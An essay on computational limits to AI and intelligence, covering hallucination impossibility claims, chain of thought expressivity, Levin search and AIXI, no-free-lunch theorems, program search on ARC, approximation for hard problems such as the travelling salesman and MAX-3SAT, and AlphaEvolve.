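"Hallucination Stations" estimates that a model performs about N² × d operations on a prompt of N tokens, each represented by d numbers, whatever the prompt asks. The small model Llama-3.2-3B always performed 109,243,372,873 operations on a 17-token prompt, whether the prompt was about renewable energy or algebra. The paper concludes that a model cannot correctly do a task that needs more than N² × d operations. It states as a theorem that if a prompt contains a task of complexity n³ or higher, where n is smaller than N, the model will unavoidably hallucinate, meaning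 it will give a wrong answer or be right only by accident.

The proof relies on the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965. The theorem shows that computers given enough extra time can solve some problems they could not solve within the original limit. It guarantees only that such problems exist, not that a particular task needs as long as the obvious method takes. The Sikkas use the example of multiplying two n-by-n matrices, which takes about n³ steps by the schoolbook method, but Volker Strassen found a faster method in 1969. The example also fails by their own count of the model's steps, which is N² × d for a prompt of N tokens. The two matrices have 2n² entries, so a prompt containing them has at least 2n² tokens, which makes N² × d far larger than n³.

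Constant factors also matter. Because n is smaller than N, n³ can exceed N² × d only if the prompt has more than d tokens, and d is 3,072 for the measured model. Another example is listing every string of k tokens from a two-token vocabulary. For k = 400, the list has 2^400 strings, too many for any person or computer to write out.

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) reviews proofs that, under realistic assumptions about numerical precision, a single pass through a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve, and most researchers believe the class is much smaller than P. A model with a fixed number of layers can perform many operations in parallel but only a few in sequence.

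Models get around this limit by writing down intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. Each new token becomes part of the input for the next pass, so both the total computation and the number of consecutive steps grow with the length of the text. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers with polynomially many steps solve exactly the problems in P. In their proof, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, and each token records one step of the machine. The transformer adds up the recorded movements to get the machine's current position on the tape, then looks up what the machine wrote the last time it was there.

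Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved a version of the time hierarchy theorem for models that use chain of thought. Increasing the number of steps from n to n^1.01, for example, makes more problems solvable. Every limit on the number of steps still excludes some problems, as it does for any computer, but which problems it excludes depends on the total number of steps, not on the computation behind one token.

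The Sikkas doubt that reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer, escape their argument. They object first that the computation for each token is still limited, but the theorems above counter this. Their second objection is better: the number of tokens allowed is far too small for many tasks. Merrill and Sabharwal themselves warn that a polynomial number of passes through a large model is probably impractical.

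In *LLM Complexity*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave five models without access to tools twelve standard problems on lists of 10 to 100 items. The number of tokens the models used had almost no relation to the problems' worst-case complexity, with rank correlations between 0.01 and 0.21. On lists of 80 items, one model needed more tokens to reach 50 per cent accuracy at sorting, which is in P, than at subset sum. Wu and colleagues suggest that sorting requires a long output in which errors build up, while a model can often find a subset by considering a few plausible candidates. The problem instances came from a generator and were not chosen to be difficult, so the result concerns typical cases.

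Longer reasoning is a poor substitute for ordinary software. *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (2026) reports that models were 10,000 to 350,000 times slower than conventional programs and much less reliable. Models also tended to do worse on tasks where they reasoned for longer, but harder tasks take longer, so this does not show that the extra reasoning hurt them. The gap in speed and reliability is a good reason to let a model write and run a program instead of working through every step itself. Futurism's *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds* quotes Vishal Sikka, who accepts this remedy, as saying that "you can build components around LLMs that overcome those limitations".

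Financial Express' *The ceiling problem* replies that tools raise the ceiling without removing it, and that a model may not recognise when it needs a tool. The first point is true of every physical computer, and of people with computers. The second is a serious concern, but it is about reliability rather than the ceiling, because recognising that a task is too long to do unaided can take less computation than doing it.

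Checking is the other remedy, but the Sikkas argue that it fails because verification is often harder than the original task. Their example is a claim that a certain route is the shortest through 20 cities, which they would check against about 10^17 alternatives. This figure assumes the checker uses no bounds or heuristics and gets no supporting proof. Checking only that a route is shorter than a stated distance takes 20 additions. John D. Cook (2025) points out in *Automation and Validation* that verifying a solution often takes far less computation than finding it. In SAT, for example, a simple program can check a satisfying assignment whether a solver, a person or an unreliable language model proposed it.

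No remedy will remove every error. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes this point about related impossibility theorems. These theorems use a diagonal argument, which constructs a problem on which every model in some class is wrong at least once. The usual proof of the time hierarchy theorem works the same way. A model can fail on infinitely many inputs of this kind and still almost never receive one.

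The Sikkas' argument mainly addresses whether an intelligent system can solve every hard problem. It would show that human-level intelligence is infeasible to run only if people could do tasks that a model with a long chain of thought, tools and checkers could not. People can also do only a limited amount of computation each second, and they use paper and calculators for long problems. The argument does not address whether training can find an intelligent system.

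## What it would cost to find intelligence by trying every program

The most direct way to look for an intelligent system is to try every program. Programs are strings of bits, so a computer can list them all in order of length. But it cannot run each one to the end before starting the next, because some programs never stop and no general test can identify all of them. The search therefore has to divide its time among the programs.

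### Levin's universal search

In 1973, Levin described a universal search that tries every program and applies to any problem whose solutions a computer can check. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* describes a version that runs in phases. In phase i, the search runs every program of fewer than i bits, and a program of l bits gets 2^i × 2^-l steps. Short programs get the most time, and each new phase doubles the time for every program. The search stops when a program produces a correct answer.

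Suppose the best program for some problem is 10 bits long and needs 8 steps, including the check. It gets 2 steps in phase 11, 4 in phase 12 and 8 in phase 13, when it succeeds. The search uses a code in which no program is the beginning of a longer one, so the fractions 2^-l add up to at most 1. Phase 13 therefore takes at most 2^13 steps, and all the phases together take at most 16,382. In general, the search takes about 2^l × t steps to find an answer that some program of l bits can produce in t steps. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) gives this bound, and the version with phases takes at most four times as many steps.

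Universal search can find shortcuts that nobody has noticed. A program that follows the rule of thumb for knight's tours has a length l that is hardly any greater for a large board than for a small one, so the search would be slower than this program by about the same factor, 2^l, on every board. Likewise, if P equals NP, universal search is already a polynomial-time method for finding satisfying assignments to SAT formulas, because 2^l does not grow with the formula.

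That factor would be 2^8000 if the fastest SAT program were 1,000 bytes long. *The New AI* acknowledges that such constants may make universal search infeasible in practice. Levin (2022), in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, notes that his notion of optimal search ignores constant factors "completely" and concludes that people must have quite efficient guessing methods built in.

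### AIXItl

Levin's search needs a quick way to check whether an answer is correct, and there is none for intelligence. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist, avoided this problem in 2000 by defining ideal behaviour mathematically. His ideal agent, AIXI, interacts with an unknown environment in cycles, each time taking an action and receiving an observation and a numerical reward. It considers every program that could have produced its observations and rewards so far, and gives a program of l bits a weight of 2^-l, so simpler explanations count for more. Then it takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer can run AIXI, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs, including some that never stop.

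AIXItl is a version of AIXI that a computer could run in principle. The basic idea, described in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, is to run every program of up to l bits for up to t steps in each cycle and pick the best output. Each program must also estimate the reward it will earn, so that the outputs can be compared. An overestimate could cause a worse program to be chosen, so AIXItl uses only programs proven never to overestimate. It finds them before it starts to act by going through every possible proof up to a chosen length.

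*Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* estimates that this preparation takes about m² × 2^m steps when proofs are limited to m bits. Each decision after that takes about 2^l × t steps. By Hutter's measure, the resulting agent is at least as good as any program within the limits that has such a proof.

### Fifty bytes

If running and testing a program took only one operation, the 10^120 operations available in the history of the universe would be enough to try every program of up to about 50 bytes. A year of the world's electricity would be enough to try every program of up to about 17 bytes. Each additional byte makes the search 256 times longer. If every program ran for 10^15 steps, the 10^120 operations would cover only programs of up to 44 bytes, the length of the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog." in plain text.

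A very short program could be intelligent if it had unlimited time. AIXItl, for example, is fairly short and would match any admissible program within its length and time limits, but only by taking an enormous number of steps. Universal search is therefore practical only if some intelligent program is both short and fast.

Nobody knows how short such a program could be. Raj (2012), in *Evolution and the structure of learning agents*, assumes 400 million bits (50 million bytes) for the smallest agent that could learn in 25 years what an average person learns in that time. He bases this on estimates of the useful information in the human genome, and warns that the true figure could be very different. The number of possible 400-million-bit programs has about 120 million digits.

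Levin's search also provides a measure of how hard a single task is, which complexity classes lack. This measure, called Kt, is the lowest sum, over all programs that generate a given solution, of the program's length in bits and the base-2 logarithm of its running time. Universal search reaches solutions in order of Kt and takes about 2^k steps to reach one with a Kt of k, so the computation available in the universe is enough to reach solutions with a Kt of up to about 399.

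This measure helps explain how engineers can find systems that enumeration cannot. Suppose they write a 10,000-byte training program and run it for 10^27 steps on data they already have. The program's length adds 80,000 to the sum, and the running time adds only 90. Unless a much shorter program would do, a universal search would have to find those 80,000 bits by trial and error, whereas the engineers can write them because they know something about the problem.

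AIXI is useless as a design, but it defines ideal behaviour without referring to brains or people. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) says it appears to be the first sound and complete theory of an agent that acts optimally in any environment a program can generate. Because the definition fits on one line, the paper suggests that ideal intelligence may have a simple description from which most of its familiar traits follow. But the definition depends on the choice of programming language, which determines the lengths of all the programs. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that a perverse choice can make AIXI behave very badly.

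### No free lunch

Enumeration ignores any structure in the problem. In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved that all search methods do equally well when averaged over all possible problems, so cleverer methods have no general advantage over enumeration.

To see why, suppose three candidates, A, B and C, each score either 0 or 1, so there are eight possible assignments of scores. If a search tries A and finds that it scores 1, four assignments remain. B scores 1 in two of them, and so does C, so A's score gives no reason to prefer either. The same is true if A scores 0. With any number of candidates, if every assignment is equally likely, the scores already found give no information about the others. Wolpert had published a similar theorem about learning in 1996, which showed that every learning method does equally well on examples it hasn't seen, averaged over all possible ways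 of labelling the data.

These no-free-lunch theorems count the different candidates a method tries, not the time it takes to choose them. Their crucial assumption is that all problems count equally in the average, and nearly all of those problems are pure noise. If a locksmith gave every setting of the 20-switch lock a click of random loudness, a louder click would not mean that the thief was getting closer. Even if clicks could only be loud or soft, a full description of such a lock would usually take about a million bits, one for each setting, whereas the rule for the badly made lock fits in one sentence.

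Real tasks are more like the badly made lock than the noisy one, because similar actions usually have similar results and a few physical laws account for a great variety of data. AIXI makes this kind of assumption by weighting simple environments as more likely. The theorems mean that a search or learning method succeeds only when its inductive bias matches the structure of the problem, and that no method can be good at everything, but they don't show that intelligence is infeasible to find.

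Raj defends a related thesis but doesn't claim to have proved it. He holds that an agent can learn efficiently only if it starts with some information about its environment, and that only slow evolutionary change or blind search can first supply this information. He estimates that the search takes far less effort if an agent of C bits can develop in stages, with some change to R bits improving it at each stage. Testing all 2^R possible changes at every stage takes a total effort proportional to 2^R × C²/R, which is exponential in R but not in C. For C = 400 million, R = 30 and a billion agents tested at a time, he estimates that the search would take 170 million years.

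A blind search through all 2^C agents would never finish. Raj avoids this by simply assuming that changing 30 bits is always enough to make progress. If each improvement required changing 60 bits, his search would take about 500 million times as long.

### Guessing the weights of a neural network

The inductive bias of a neural network could come from gradient descent or from the way the network is built. In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the two by replacing gradient descent with guessing. They drew all of a network's parameters at random, again and again, until the network classified every training image correctly, and then tested it on new images.

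The network was LeNet, an early image classifier with more than 10,000 parameters. Chiang and colleagues drew each parameter at random from between −1 and 1. The network had to tell apart two classes of image, both taken either from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, or from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The training sets contained between 2 and 32 images. A guessed network this large could easily have fit so few images and still misclassified 10,000 test images.

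The guessed networks did about as well on new images as networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the slope of the loss from a few examples at a time. Loss is the measure of error that training reduces, and the result held only when Chiang and colleagues compared networks with similar loss. Otherwise, the networks trained by SGD did much better. Two networks can both classify every training image correctly and still differ in loss, because one separates the classes by a wider margin.

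Chiang and colleagues explained their result with what they called the volume hypothesis. The hypothesis is that, among the parameter settings that fit the training data, those that also work on new data fill far more of the parameter space than those that don't, so a random setting that fits the training data will usually work on new data too.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion with a different method in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). They trained between 10,000 and a million networks in each experiment and counted how often SGD arrived at each pattern of answers on the test images. They compared these frequencies with the probability of getting the same pattern from random parameters that fit the training data. The two agreed closely, although the probabilities ranged over hundreds of orders of magnitude. However, they estimated the probabilities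 for random parameters with an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks, not by sampling parameters at random.

*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) proves that guessing a large network's parameters can work when a much narrower network could have produced the data. The large network computes the same function as the narrow one if some of its units copy the narrow network and the rest have no effect on the output. Setting a unit's outgoing parameters to zero silences it, whatever its incoming parameters are. A simple function therefore corresponds to a huge number of parameter settings, so random draws favour it. *Neural Redshift* (2024) supports this with an experiment in which guessing stopped working when the network had an unusual design that didn't favour simple functions.

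Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and found a flaw in it. Chiang and colleagues had started SGD from parameters between −1 and 1, much larger than usual. At that size, the loss and its slope become tiny as soon as a network classifies the training images correctly, so SGD almost stops. Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 networks by each method to tell the digit 0 from 7, using 16 images.

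| Method | Average accuracy on new images |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 82.8% |
| SGD, starting as Chiang and colleagues did | 83.6% |
| SGD, starting from standard values | 96.3% |

They also used guessed networks as starting points for SGD, which raised the average accuracy from 82.5 to 95 per cent. Making the networks wider helped SGD but not guessing. Adding layers made guessing worse and either hurt SGD or made no difference to it.

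Theory hasn't settled the question. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied matrix factorization, a simplified model of a neural network. They proved that guessing weights works less well as the network gets wider, until it is no better than ignoring the data. For one version of the model, they also proved that guessing works better with more layers, the opposite of what Peleg and Hein saw in real networks. Choosing between two digits at random would be right about 50 per cent of the time, so in Peleg and Hein's experiment the network's design accounts for a good part of the accuracy and SGD for most of the rest.

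Random guessing is a hopeless way to build AI, whichever side is right about the source of the bias. If each image has two possible labels, random guesses for n images are all correct once in 2^n attempts on average. That is one in 65,536 for 16 images and one in 4.3 billion for 32. Guessing the labels of about 400 images would use up the universe's 10^120 operations. SGD can train Peleg and Hein's narrowest network, which has only 269 parameters in the version for digits, to fit 400 images perfectly.

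Random networks don't answer at random, so the true rate is somewhat different, but Peleg and Hein found that the computation needed still grows exponentially, so they kept to small training sets. For sets of 100 to 1,000 images, the conference slides for *Loss Landscapes are all you need* report two other methods that use no gradients. One changes a single parameter at a time, and the other tries small random changes to the best network so far. Both did about as well as SGD, but the error guides their search, so they aren't blind.

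The theorem of Buzaglo and colleagues shows the same gap between the data and the computation needed. Let p be the probability that a random network computes exactly the right function. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/p, while the number of guesses can be as large as 1/p. If p is 2^-100, their formula gives about 780 examples for at least a 90 per cent chance of 90 per cent accuracy, but finding the network could take about 10^30 guesses. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, extend the theory to continuous parameters and to data with some false labels. They too say that such a learner "cannot be feasibly implemented".

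### Program search on the ARC puzzles

Brute force has done better on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that François Chollet released in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Chollet meant the puzzles to be easy for people but hard for programs that rely on practice with similar tasks.

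In the first competition, in 2020, the best entry solved 20 per cent of the hidden puzzles. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that 49 per cent were solved by at least one entry, and that most of the successful entries used some form of brute-force program search. Entrants using this method first wrote a domain-specific language, a small set of operations suited to the puzzles, such as rotating a grid or filling in a shape. A computer then tried combinations of these operations until one gave the right result on all the examples.

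This search is feasible because the programs are short. With 100 operations to choose from, there are 100 million four-step programs, about as many as there are 27-bit strings. In a general-purpose programming language, the same four steps might take hundreds of bytes. People supplied most of the necessary inductive bias by building it into the operations. *Hey Pentti, We Did (More of) It!* (2025) quotes Chollet as saying that, with the right language, even crude brute force can solve ARC at human level.

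The number of possible sequences grows exponentially with length, reaching 10^20 at ten operations, so trying them all soon becomes impractical. *MADIL* (2025) notes that such searches often stop at a depth of three or four. Guiding the search with a neural network helps, but only to a limited extent. In *Towards Efficient Neurally-Guided Program Induction for ARC-AGI* (2024), two guided methods tended to fail on puzzles that needed more than five or six operations. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) found that guided and unguided searches with similar computing budgets both scored in the 40 per cent range.

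The organisers saw the success of brute force as a flaw in the benchmark, because it meant the benchmark could reward computing power over reasoning. For the second version, ARC-AGI-2, they removed or redesigned puzzles that were too easy to solve by brute force, according to *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026).

Trained models have since scored far higher than program search on the original puzzles, now known as ARC-AGI-1. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reports in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) that the model scored 97.5 per cent. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98 per cent at 52 cents per puzzle. The foundation tests commercial models on a different set of hidden puzzles from the one used in the competitions, so these scores are only roughly comparable with earlier ones.

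In a sense, these models also search when they write long chains of thought. Chollet compared OpenAI's early reasoning models to brute force over a well-constrained space, and *MADIL* makes a similar point about systems that generate huge numbers of candidate answers. But training determines which candidates a model is likely to produce, so nobody has to write the list of operations by hand.

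## Good-enough solutions to hard problems

The reply to the sceptics holds that intelligence needs only good-enough answers, and that these are often cheap. "Good enough" can mean at least four things:

- An approximation algorithm is a fast method that guarantees an answer within a stated distance of the best one, for every instance.
- A heuristic usually gets close to the best answer but guarantees nothing.
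- A randomised algorithm may give the exact answer with high probability. The Miller-Rabin test for primes, for instance, lets a number that is not prime pass one round with a probability of at most 1/4. Such a number has less than one chance in 10^30 of passing 50 rounds.
- Satisficing means accepting the first option that meets a fixed standard, however far it is from the best.

Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, introduced the idea of satisficing in 1955 and the word in 1956. One of his examples was a person selling a house, who decides on an acceptable price and takes the first offer that reaches it. If one offer in 50 is high enough, the seller needs about 50 offers on average, however many possible buyers there are. The effort depends on how common acceptable options are, not on the size of the search space. Satisficing does not help a thief with the 400-switch lock, because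 only one setting opens it.

Later researchers built formal standards on Simon's idea that rational choice has to allow for limited time and knowledge. In 1995 Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian called an agent bounded-optimal if its program does at least as well as any other program that the same machine could run in the same environment. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths apply a similar standard, resource rationality, to people. They define the best mental strategy as the one whose decisions are worth most after subtracting the value of the time and effort spent on them. Under both standards, the best program may still answer some questions imperfectly. The machine can run such a program by definition, but finding it could be infeasible. Human brains presumably don't run the best possible program, so a machine could match them without running one.

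### The travelling salesman

The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a list once and returns home. It is NP-hard. How close a fast algorithm is guaranteed to get to the shortest route depends on the properties of the distances between cities.

If the distances can be any numbers, no fast algorithm can guarantee a tour within 100 times the length of the shortest, or within any other fixed multiple, unless P equals NP. Such an algorithm could also decide whether a road map allows a round trip that visits every town exactly once, which is an NP-hard problem. We would set the distance between two towns to 1 if a road joins them directly and to an enormous number otherwise. A tour that uses only roads is then so much shorter than any other that the algorithm must return one if one exists.

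Real distances usually obey the triangle inequality, which means that a detour through a third city is never shorter than going direct. *Limits of Approximation Algorithms* (2010) uses this to show how to find a tour at most twice as long as the shortest one. The method starts with the shortest set of links that connects all the cities. This set is no longer than the shortest tour, because removing one link from that tour leaves all the cities connected. Walking along every link twice visits every city and returns to the start, and skipping cities already visited never makes the walk longer.

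In 1976 Nicos Christofides reduced this to 1.5 times. His algorithm pairs up the cities where an odd number of links meet, keeping the total distance between partners as short as possible, and adds a link for each pair instead of doubling every link. Every city then has an even number of links, so a walk can use each link exactly once. The added links are together at most half as long as the best tour. This is because the best tour, with the other cities skipped, splits into two sets of alternate links. Each set pairs up all the odd cities, and the shorter set is at most half the length of the tour.

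*A (Slightly) Improved Approximation Algorithm for Metric TSP* (2020) was the first paper to improve on 1.5 for general distances of this kind, but only by about 10^-36. Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2025), in *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures*, proved that it is NP-hard to guarantee a tour less than 111/110 times the length of the shortest, which is about 0.9 per cent longer. The best possible guarantee lies between these figures. For straight-line distances on a flat map, Liu, Spalding-Jamieson and Zheng (2026), in *Improved Approximation and Hardness Bounds for β-TSP*, note that fast algorithms can get as close to the shortest tour as required, although greater precision takes more time.

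Heuristics do far better on real maps than any of the general guarantees. The University of Waterloo's *World TSP* page describes a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world. The number of possible tours has about 11 million digits, yet the best known tour, from October 2025, is about 7.5 million kilometres long and at most 0.0471 per cent longer than the shortest.

Proving this doesn't require knowing the shortest tour. The researchers relaxed the rules so that a solution could use fractions of links, which allows every real tour and many impossible ones. The shortest solution under these looser rules is therefore no longer than the shortest real tour. A computer can find it with a standard technique called linear programming, and adding rules that all real tours obey brings its length closer to that of the shortest real tour.

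In 2003 the Danish computer scientist Keld Helsgaun found his first tour for this map, which was within 0.07 per cent of the shortest. Over twenty-two years, several people have narrowed that gap by only about 0.02 percentage points. *Complexity no Bar to AI* remarks that the last fraction of a percentage point can take an enormous amount of computation.

Much of the effort of solving a hard problem can go into proving that a solution is the best possible. The University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* describes the search for the shortest tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea. Within an hour of receiving the data, Helsgaun found a tour less than 0.1 per cent longer than the shortest. By the next day he had the shortest tour, but nobody could be sure of that for another two months. The whole project took three months and about 44 years of processor time.

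Maps suit heuristics for the travelling salesman problem because nearby cities usually belong close together on the tour, and a heuristic can replace a few links and immediately check whether the tour is shorter. Other hard problems may lack such clues.

### Chess and Go

The usual estimate of 10^120 possible chess games comes from Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives about 1,000 possibilities, and a typical game lasts 40 moves per side. Shannon wrote that a machine checking one game every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move, but the correct figure is about 3 × 10^106 years. Many games pass through the same positions, so there are far fewer positions than games. *Learning to Play* (2026) puts the number at 10^47.

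Shannon proposed that a chess machine should look only a few moves ahead and use a formula to estimate how good each resulting position is. The formula could, for example, add up the values of the pieces and adjust for weaknesses such as badly placed pawns. The machine would then choose the move with the best estimated outcome, assuming its opponent always picked the best reply. He also suggested ignoring moves that seemed pointless and looking further ahead after promising ones.

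In 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. IBM's *Deep Blue* attributes the computer's strength to brute force, as it evaluated 200 million positions a second. At that speed it could examine about 36 billion positions in three minutes, a negligible share of 10^47 positions. It relied on human knowledge to judge them. Slides from the chip-design conference Hot Chips list including every evaluation term from chess books as part of the design philosophy.

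AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned to evaluate positions by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a position and estimates who will win and which moves are worth examining. AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs, examined 70 million, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). AlphaZero won 28 of their 100 games and drew the rest. Some critics thought the match conditions handicapped Stockfish, but AlphaZero also won a longer match in 2018 under conditions closer to normal play.

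AlphaZero searched 875 times fewer positions, but its computation did not fall by the same factor, because it had to run each position through a large neural network and train that network on tens of millions of games. The training only had to be done once, though, and AlphaZero could use the resulting evaluation in every later game.

Learning mattered even more in Go, which has about 10^170 legal positions. *Learning to Play* says that nobody managed to write a successful evaluation for Go by hand, so programs had to learn one, at first from records of human games and later by playing themselves. Nobody has solved either game by working out whether the first player can force a win, but to beat every human, a program only has to make fewer or smaller mistakes than they do.

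### Finding proofs

Mathematicians can check a fully detailed proof mechanically, but the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length. Even deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most a given length is NP-hard in the usual formal systems.

AI systems have nevertheless become very good at difficult mathematics. FrontierMath is a set of problems that mathematicians wrote for the research organisation Epoch AI. The best score on Tier 4, its hardest level, was about 5 per cent when the tier launched in July 2025. In September 2026, QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version. The model then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. A computer checks the answers automatically, so a system can score well without giving a rigorous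 proof. The mathematicians who wrote the problems also knew the answers in advance, unlike researchers working on open questions.

Dean and Naibo expect open questions to remain difficult for computers. They consider three apparent counterexamples: the SAT solver's result on Pythagorean triples, a theorem prover's solution to a problem in algebra, and a construction that a language model helped to find. They classify all three as brute force and argue that such methods can settle only statements of low logical complexity, roughly those we can confirm by checking a single finite object. A claim that some arrangement of points exists is of this type, because anyone can check the arrangement, but a claim about all whole numbers usually is not.

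But a proof is finite, so a computer can check it even when the theorem covers infinitely many cases. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano et al., 2025) describes an example from the study of small sets that contain a line in every direction, in number systems with finitely many elements. One AI system found a general construction, a second proved that it works, and a third wrote the proof in a language that a computer can verify. So automated systems can find and prove general results in at least some cases, but this example doesn't show how many open questions they could answer.

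### Searching for programs with a language model

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, found the construction. It searches through programs, as universal search does, but a language model proposes the candidates. The user supplies a starting program and a way to score the results. The model proposes changes to the code, and AlphaEvolve runs and scores each new program. It then gives the model some of the better programs found so far to change further.

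Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report that AlphaEvolve can improve programs of up to hundreds of lines using thousands of suggestions from a language model. Its predecessor, FunSearch, needed millions of suggestions to improve 10 or 20 lines. Trying every possible program, from the shortest up, would not get past about 50 bytes, or one or two lines, even with all the computation in the history of the universe. AlphaEvolve can search so much further because the language model learned from existing code what useful programs tend to look like. Training the model took a great deal of computation, but the same model can be used for many different problems.

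Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction on about 75 per cent of them and beat it on about 20 per cent. It also found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method takes 64, and Strassen's method from 1969 takes 49.

Georgiev and colleagues give several reasons why searching for programs can be easier than searching directly for the objects they produce. Elegant mathematical objects often have short descriptions as code, many different programs can produce the same object, and the messy objects where a direct search gets stuck may have no simple program. For most problems they let AlphaEvolve design search methods instead of final answers. Each method had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best answer so far, so one suggestion from the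 language model could lead to a search through millions of candidates with little computation. On one fairly easy problem, beating the published result cost only a few dollars in language-model use.

AlphaEvolve needs a score that a computer can calculate, and it works best when small improvements to a solution raise the score smoothly. It also relies heavily on people to set up the problem. Georgiev and colleagues usually did this in a few hours or less, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

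Much of the search is wasted, at least in similar systems. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 121 runs of four openly available systems. About 30 per cent of the lines of code the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. The most common change was to adjust a numerical setting, although larger changes to a program's design were more likely to help. Each run had 100 rounds, but the best program typically descended from the starting program in only four to six steps. A high score therefore does not always mean that a system has invented a new method.

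### Problems that resist approximation

For some NP-hard problems, even getting close to the best answer is NP-hard, so accepting a slightly worse answer does not make the problem easier in the worst case. The examples so far may therefore give too favourable an impression.

MAX-3SAT is the problem of finding an assignment that satisfies as many clauses of a SAT formula as possible. If every clause contains three different variables, a random assignment satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average. In 1997 Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing any fixed fraction above 7/8 is NP-hard, even when some assignment satisfies every clause. So if P is not equal to NP, no fast method can guarantee noticeably more than the random average.

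Most of this result follows from another of Håstad's theorems, which Liu and colleagues use in their work on the travelling salesman problem. The theorem concerns equations that fix whether the sum of three variables, each 0 or 1, is even or odd. Random values satisfy half of these equations on average. Håstad proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish systems where some assignment satisfies nearly all the equations from systems where no assignment satisfies much more than half.

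Each equation can be written as four clauses, each ruling out one of the four wrong ways to set its variables. An assignment that satisfies the equation satisfies all four clauses, and any other assignment satisfies exactly three. If only half of the equations can hold at once, at most 7/8 of the clauses can be satisfied, which is halfway between 3/4 and 1. A fast algorithm that guaranteed 90 per cent of the achievable number of clauses would therefore tell the two kinds of system apart.

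Approximating the largest clique is harder still. A clique is a group of people who all know each other, and one person counts as a clique of size one. Håstad and later David Zuckerman showed that, unless P equals NP, fast algorithms for large networks can guarantee little more than a clique of one person. In a network of a million people, for example, a fast algorithm might be unable to tell whether the largest clique has 100,000 people or 10. The theorem describes what happens as networks grow, so these numbers only illustrate the scale of the gap.

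| Problem | What fast algorithms can guarantee | What is NP-hard to guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Travelling salesman on a flat map | A tour as close to the shortest as desired | The shortest tour |
| Travelling salesman with the triangle inequality | Just under 1.5 times the shortest | Less than 111/110 times the shortest |
| Travelling salesman with any distances | No fixed multiple of the shortest | Any fixed multiple |
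| MAX-3SAT with three different variables per clause | 7/8 of the clauses | Any fixed fraction above 7/8 |
| Largest clique among n people | Little better than one person | A clique within a factor of n^0.99 of the largest |

### Approximation and models of the mind

The same difficulty affects a leading theory of how people think. Many cognitive scientists model perception, language and reasoning as Bayesian inference, which means using prior knowledge and new evidence to work out how probable each explanation is. A doctor who hears a cough, for example, should consider how common each illness is and how often it causes coughing. A Bayesian network represents such knowledge as variables, with arrows from causes to effects and a probability for each effect given its causes.

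CNRS's *Computational complexity of Bayesian inference* reports that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, and that Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximate inference is too. Answering "50 per cent" for every probability gives an error of at most 50 percentage points, and Dagum and Luby showed that guaranteeing any smaller error is NP-hard.

A Bayesian network can represent a SAT formula by setting each variable with a coin toss and treating the truth of the formula as the evidence. Suppose an algorithm could estimate the probability that a variable A is true, given that the formula is true, with an error always below one half. If the estimate is above one half, the real probability cannot be zero, so some satisfying assignment makes A true. Otherwise the real probability cannot be one, so some satisfying assignment makes A false. Fixing A to that value and repeating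 the process for each remaining variable would produce a satisfying assignment, if one exists.

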